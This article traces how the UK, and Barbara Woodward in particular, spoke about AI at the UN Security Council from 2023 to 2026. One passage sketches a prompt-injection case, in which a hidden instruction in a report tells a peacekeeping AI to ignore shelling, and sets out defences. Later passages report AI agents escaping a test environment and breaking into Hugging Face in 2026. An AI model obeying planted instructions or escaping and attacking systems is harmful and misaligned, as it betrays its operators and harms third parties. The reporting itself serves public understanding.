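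Woodward took over the chair from Cleverly at some point before the meeting ended at 12.15. The official record lists "Mr. Cleverly/Dame Barbara Woodward" as President but does not show when the handover happened. The delegate of the United Arab Emirates, the third member to speak after Cleverly, thanked "Mr. President", while Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, the second-to-last speaker, thanked "Madam President". Woodward may therefore have chaired only a few speeches or most of the debate. The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, mentions only Cleverly. Woodward gave no speech on AI that day, though she presumably gave the brief closing thanks to the experts, which the record attributes to "the President".

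### Was the Council the right place?

Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence: High-level Briefing* (2023), a preview published on 17 July, predicted that members would disagree about whether the Council was the right forum for AI. They did disagree, but only Russia questioned whether the Council should have held the meeting.

Cleverly argued that AI "will affect the work of the Council" whether or not members discussed it. It could upset the balance between nuclear powers, speed up disinformation and help governments or armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. It also raised the question of who is accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield. Several elected members agreed that the Council had a role. Malta wanted it to anticipate threats, and Switzerland said the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI, guided by whatever legal framework the General Assembly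 produced.

Dmitry Polyanskiy, representing Russia, called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace and security "somewhat artificial". He said the concept note gave no concrete arguments for the connection, only a collection of technological trends that could apply to any field. He added that he had put the question to an AI system and that its answer supported his view, but the answer he read out began by stating that AI could pose certain threats to international peace and security, and went on to list cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

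Polyanskiy's criticism of the note had some merit. Its passages on drug discovery and weather forecasting had little to do with the Council, and the survey of peacekeepers covered all false information, not just the kind AI produces. But the Council deploys peacekeepers and is responsible for their mandates, so a technology that makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce is clearly relevant to its work. Russia had a stronger case when it warned against duplication, because a group of government experts was already discussing autonomous weapons under an existing weapons convention, and a General Assembly working group was dealing with the security of information technology. Polyanskiy also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which put Russia at odds with Guterres.

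Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, revealed that ChatGPT had written his opening paragraph, then made a more moderate objection. He said companies had developed AI mostly for civilian use and its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, so it was premature to see it mainly as a matter of international security. He asked members not to "overly securitize" the subject by concentrating discussion in the Council, and said the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was the best place for a long-term discussion. He still wanted the Council to respond to incidents involving AI and to warn sternly about combining it with weapons of mass destruction.

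Harold Agyeman of Ghana thanked the UK for holding the debate and saw uses for AI in early warning, mediation and the protection of peacekeepers. But he argued that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider UN membership had an equal stake in the result and rules without global consensus would be hard to enforce. His argument seems right, because the Council can bind every UN member with the votes of a few, and its permanent members include the US and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries. Governments with little AI of their own had good reason to prefer a forum where no country has a veto.

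The UK could accept much of this because it had asked the Council only to discuss AI, not to regulate it. Brazil and Ghana objected more to what might follow from the meeting than to the meeting.

The meeting produced no formal outcome, as Security Council Report had forecast on 2 July. The official record contains no vote and no agreed text. The United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023) counted three resolutions and five press statements that month, none of them on AI, and no presidential statements, which need the agreement of all 15 members. After Polyanskiy's speech, any agreed text on AI would have been hard to get. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our July Forecast* (2023) recorded only that members had offered "contrasting perspectives". More than two years later, members still disagreed about the Council's role, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level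 Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

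## Speaking for the UK on artificial intelligence after July 2023

Woodward discussed AI in two statements to the Security Council after the July 2023 meeting. The first was on 20 June 2024, during a wider debate on cybersecurity, and the second was on 21 October 2024, during a wider debate on scientific developments. When the Council met specifically to discuss AI, a colleague or a minister spoke for the UK.

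### National and personal views

The government publishes speeches like these under the label "UK statement". Officials in London and at the UK Mission normally agree the position beforehand, and ministers answer for it. Woodward was presumably senior enough to shape a draft, but an outsider cannot tell which sentences she added, softened or would have preferred to leave out. She could argue against a policy in private or resign over it, but she could not tell the Council that she disagreed, so her speeches do not show whether she believed what she said.

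Different British speakers used the same material in their statements on AI. In December 2023 Mungo Woodifield, a spokesperson for the UK Mission, listed the four principles that Cleverly had presented in July (open, responsible, secure and resilient) in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*. He was presenting the government's position rather than a personal philosophy. A year later Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, told the Council that the UK was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's Department of Peace Operations. The British speaker at an informal meeting in April 2025 repeated this in nearly the same words, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

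Woodward made her own two statements under different governments, the first under Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, two weeks before they lost the 2024 election, and the second under Keir Starmer's Labour Party. In both, she presented AI as a useful technology that hostile groups could exploit. The similarity probably reflects continuity in British policy, and doesn't show whether she agreed with it. Her answers to reporters in July 2023 are slightly better evidence of how she thought about AI, since she may have chosen the examples herself, but she was speaking for the government then too.

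### Cybersecurity, June 2024

In her statement of 20 June, *Cyber threats will present an ever greater number of risks*, Woodward picked out three trends: ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays; AI; and the growing market in commercial hacking tools. In her four sentences on AI, she said that attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI systems to make them behave in a particular way or to manipulate their decisions, and that keeping the peace would "require AI systems to be secure by design".

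A system is secure by design if its makers plan for attacks from the start, instead of fixing weaknesses after attackers exploit them. Suppose a peacekeeping mission uses an AI system to read incoming reports and flag ceasefire violations. An armed group could hide an instruction in a report telling the system to ignore shelling in one district, and a carelessly built system might obey. Designers who expected this would make the system treat reports only as information, limit what it could do without a person's approval, and test it with hostile reports before anyone relied on it. They would also have to keep testing it. The British speaker made this point in April 2025, when he said that cybersecurity must be a core requirement throughout a system's life cycle, not only during development.

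Woodward told the Council that the need for secure systems was "why the UK held the first ever Council debate on AI", which oversimplifies the UK's reasons. The concept note for that debate listed the hijacking of poorly secured AI as only one danger among many, and the government probably chose the subject mainly because of its coming summit on AI safety. She also cited guidelines on developing secure AI systems, which the UK had published with the United States and what she called "a cross-regional group of eighteen states". This is a better example because such guidelines, though voluntary, give developers something specific to follow, which a Council debate does not.

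She also asked for a better understanding of how cyber threats would change as the use of AI grew. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, has since measured some of that change. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan also described several incidents from the summer of 2026, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, in which AI agents working on tasks set by people took serious actions their operators had not intended. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.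 Woodward was right to expect cyber threats to change, but she had described people tampering with AI systems, whereas in the July break-in the AI agents were the attackers. Secure design is still part of the answer, though it now has to cover all the ordinary software that an AI system might attack.

### Scientific developments, October 2024

Four months later the Council discussed how scientific advances affect international peace and security. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress...*, Woodward grouped AI with neurotechnology and engineering biology, and said that the risks compound as these fields converge. She also warned that quantum computers might one day break the encryption that protects humanitarian operations. She said that governments and other groups were already using AI "to spread disinformation at scale", and that the UK was responding with data-driven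 tools and local systems for checking information.

Her second point was that many advances are dual use, meaning that the same technology can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. For example, a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps a drug company discard dangerous candidates, but it could also help someone find a poison. A ban would prevent both uses, so governments mostly try to control who has access to a technology and what they do with it. Woodward said the Council had a role in promoting national, regional and international approaches to governance that would reduce the risks while still allowing economic growth. This was a slightly larger role than the UK had proposed for the Council in 2023, when the concept note referred to monitoring and preventing risks. It was still well short of writing the rules, which Brazil and Ghana had wanted to leave to the wider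 membership.

She then argued that the Council could act sooner if it made better use of data. Early-warning systems combine information such as food prices, rainfall and reports of violence to estimate where fighting or hunger may come next. Woodward said the UK had supported the African Union's early-warning mechanism and the UN's Complex Risk Analytics Fund. But the Council often has plenty of warning and still cannot agree. The following month, Russia vetoed the resolution on Sudan that the UK had helped to write, a year and a half into the war there.

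According to Security Council Report, the meeting produced a presidential statement, written by Switzerland, in which the Council agreed to consider scientific advances more systematically. Woodward had endorsed a similar recommendation from the experts who briefed the meeting. All 15 members, including Russia, accepted the text, perhaps because it was about science in general and committed them to very little.

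Woodward again spoke about subjects related to AI on 24 March 2025, in a debate on peacekeeping. In *UN peace operations need to become more agile and responsive*, she said that misinformation and "new technologies" were reshaping conflicts. She wanted missions to use digital tools and "data-driven decision-making", and peacekeepers to train for cyber warfare and disinformation campaigns. AI could be involved in all of these, but she did not mention it. She does not appear to have made further public remarks on AI, either in her last months in New York or as Deputy National Security Adviser, though she may well deal with it in private.

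### Other British speakers

The United States called the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea planned another for September 2025. Members also held informal Arria-formula meetings on the subject. The UK sent its Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, to the September meeting, nine days before Woodward's term ended. His speech was titled *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

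| Date | Meeting | UK speaker | Main points on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation | Mungo Woodifield | Cheap disinformation; the four British principles |
| 20 June 2024 | Cybersecurity | Barbara Woodward | Manipulation of AI systems; security by design |
| 21 October 2024 | Scientific developments | Barbara Woodward | Disinformation; dual use; early warning |
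| 19 December 2024 | Formal meeting on AI | James Kariuki | Benefits for peacekeeping and development |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting on safe and trustworthy AI | An unnamed man | Peacekeeping, safety research, online hate speech |
| 24 September 2025 | Formal meeting on AI | David Lammy | Superintelligence, new weapons, miscalculation |

Disinformation was the most persistent concern. Woodifield said AI let hostile groups spread false information in hundreds of languages, more quickly and cheaply than before, with billions of people expected to vote in 2024. The speaker in April 2025 said the UK had worked with the UN's office for the prevention of genocide on a method for monitoring hate speech on social media.

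Kariuki was the most optimistic. He gave the risks of conflict one sentence and then moved to early warning, medical diagnosis and the £58 million that the UK had given to AI research laboratories in six African countries. The American hosts had asked members how to govern AI while "narrowing digital divides", so he was partly answering their question. The other speakers were also partly answering the questions put to them, so differences between the statements alone do not show that British policy changed.

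Lammy's speech seems to mark a change in how seriously the government took AI's future. He told the Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He warned that AI could give hostile groups access to new chemical and biological weapons, and could lead governments to miscalculate or unintentionally escalate a conflict. His answer was "resilience", which he explained as learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society.

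Even so, Lammy did not say that people might lose control of such systems. He described superintelligence as able to "act on our behalf". Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist and one of the meeting's expert speakers, said that researchers did not know how to reliably control the most advanced AI, and that future systems might escape human control irreversibly, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Lammy praised the international safety report that Bengio chaired.

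Woodward did not mention superintelligence or loss of control in her statements of June 2024, October 2024 and March 2025. She came closest in July 2023, when she told reporters to imagine somebody putting AI in control of nuclear weapons. In that example a person recklessly hands over control, whereas Bengio was worried about systems that people might be unable to take control back from. None of the three later statements was for a meeting about advanced AI, so her silence does not mean that she thought the danger was small.

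### The Council since Woodward left

The Council has returned to AI several times since October 2025 without agreeing on much. The General Assembly has created most of the new institutions. In August 2025 it set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual "global dialogue" on governing it. By then, Guterres's advisory board had considered the idea of an international agency, which he had raised in 2023, and decided not to recommend one for the time being.

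On 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international security. Slovenia initiated it, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it. The UK was not among them. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the four said that any use of AI must comply with international law and promised to keep following its effects on the Council's work, but they took no direct position on how to govern it. Slovenia had said in April that it was ready to consider "concrete actions by the Council", so the statement, which represented only four of the fifteen members, looks like a fallback. Russia had told the April meeting that AI was not directly related to international peace and security and did not belong on the Council's agenda.

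In 2026 AI became harder to keep off the Security Council's agenda. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, Stanciuc reported. France, which held the Council's presidency in September, called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) noted that it was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

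Bengio spoke again, this time with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. They made more specific requests than the experts had in 2023, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and companies to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that countries kept them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried more about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful systems. He wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents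 had done.

France argued that AI belonged before the Council because it spreads dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields, much as Woodward had argued in 2024. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Speaking for the UK, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments must make AI safe and AI companies transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. He added that countries would gain the full benefits only with regulation, putting more weight on it than Lammy had a year earlier. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide its own controls.

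AI also came up in meetings on other subjects, as the UK had suggested in its 2023 concept note. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, the Council discussed terrorists' use of AI and drones. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its wording on technology and on particular groups. A resolution devoted to AI still seems a long way off because the United States resists global governance, Russia wants national control, and either can veto it.

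The Council discussed AI and drones again on 24 November, in a meeting on whether efforts to resolve conflicts could keep pace with them. In 2023, Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control. With five weeks of that year left, he told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported.
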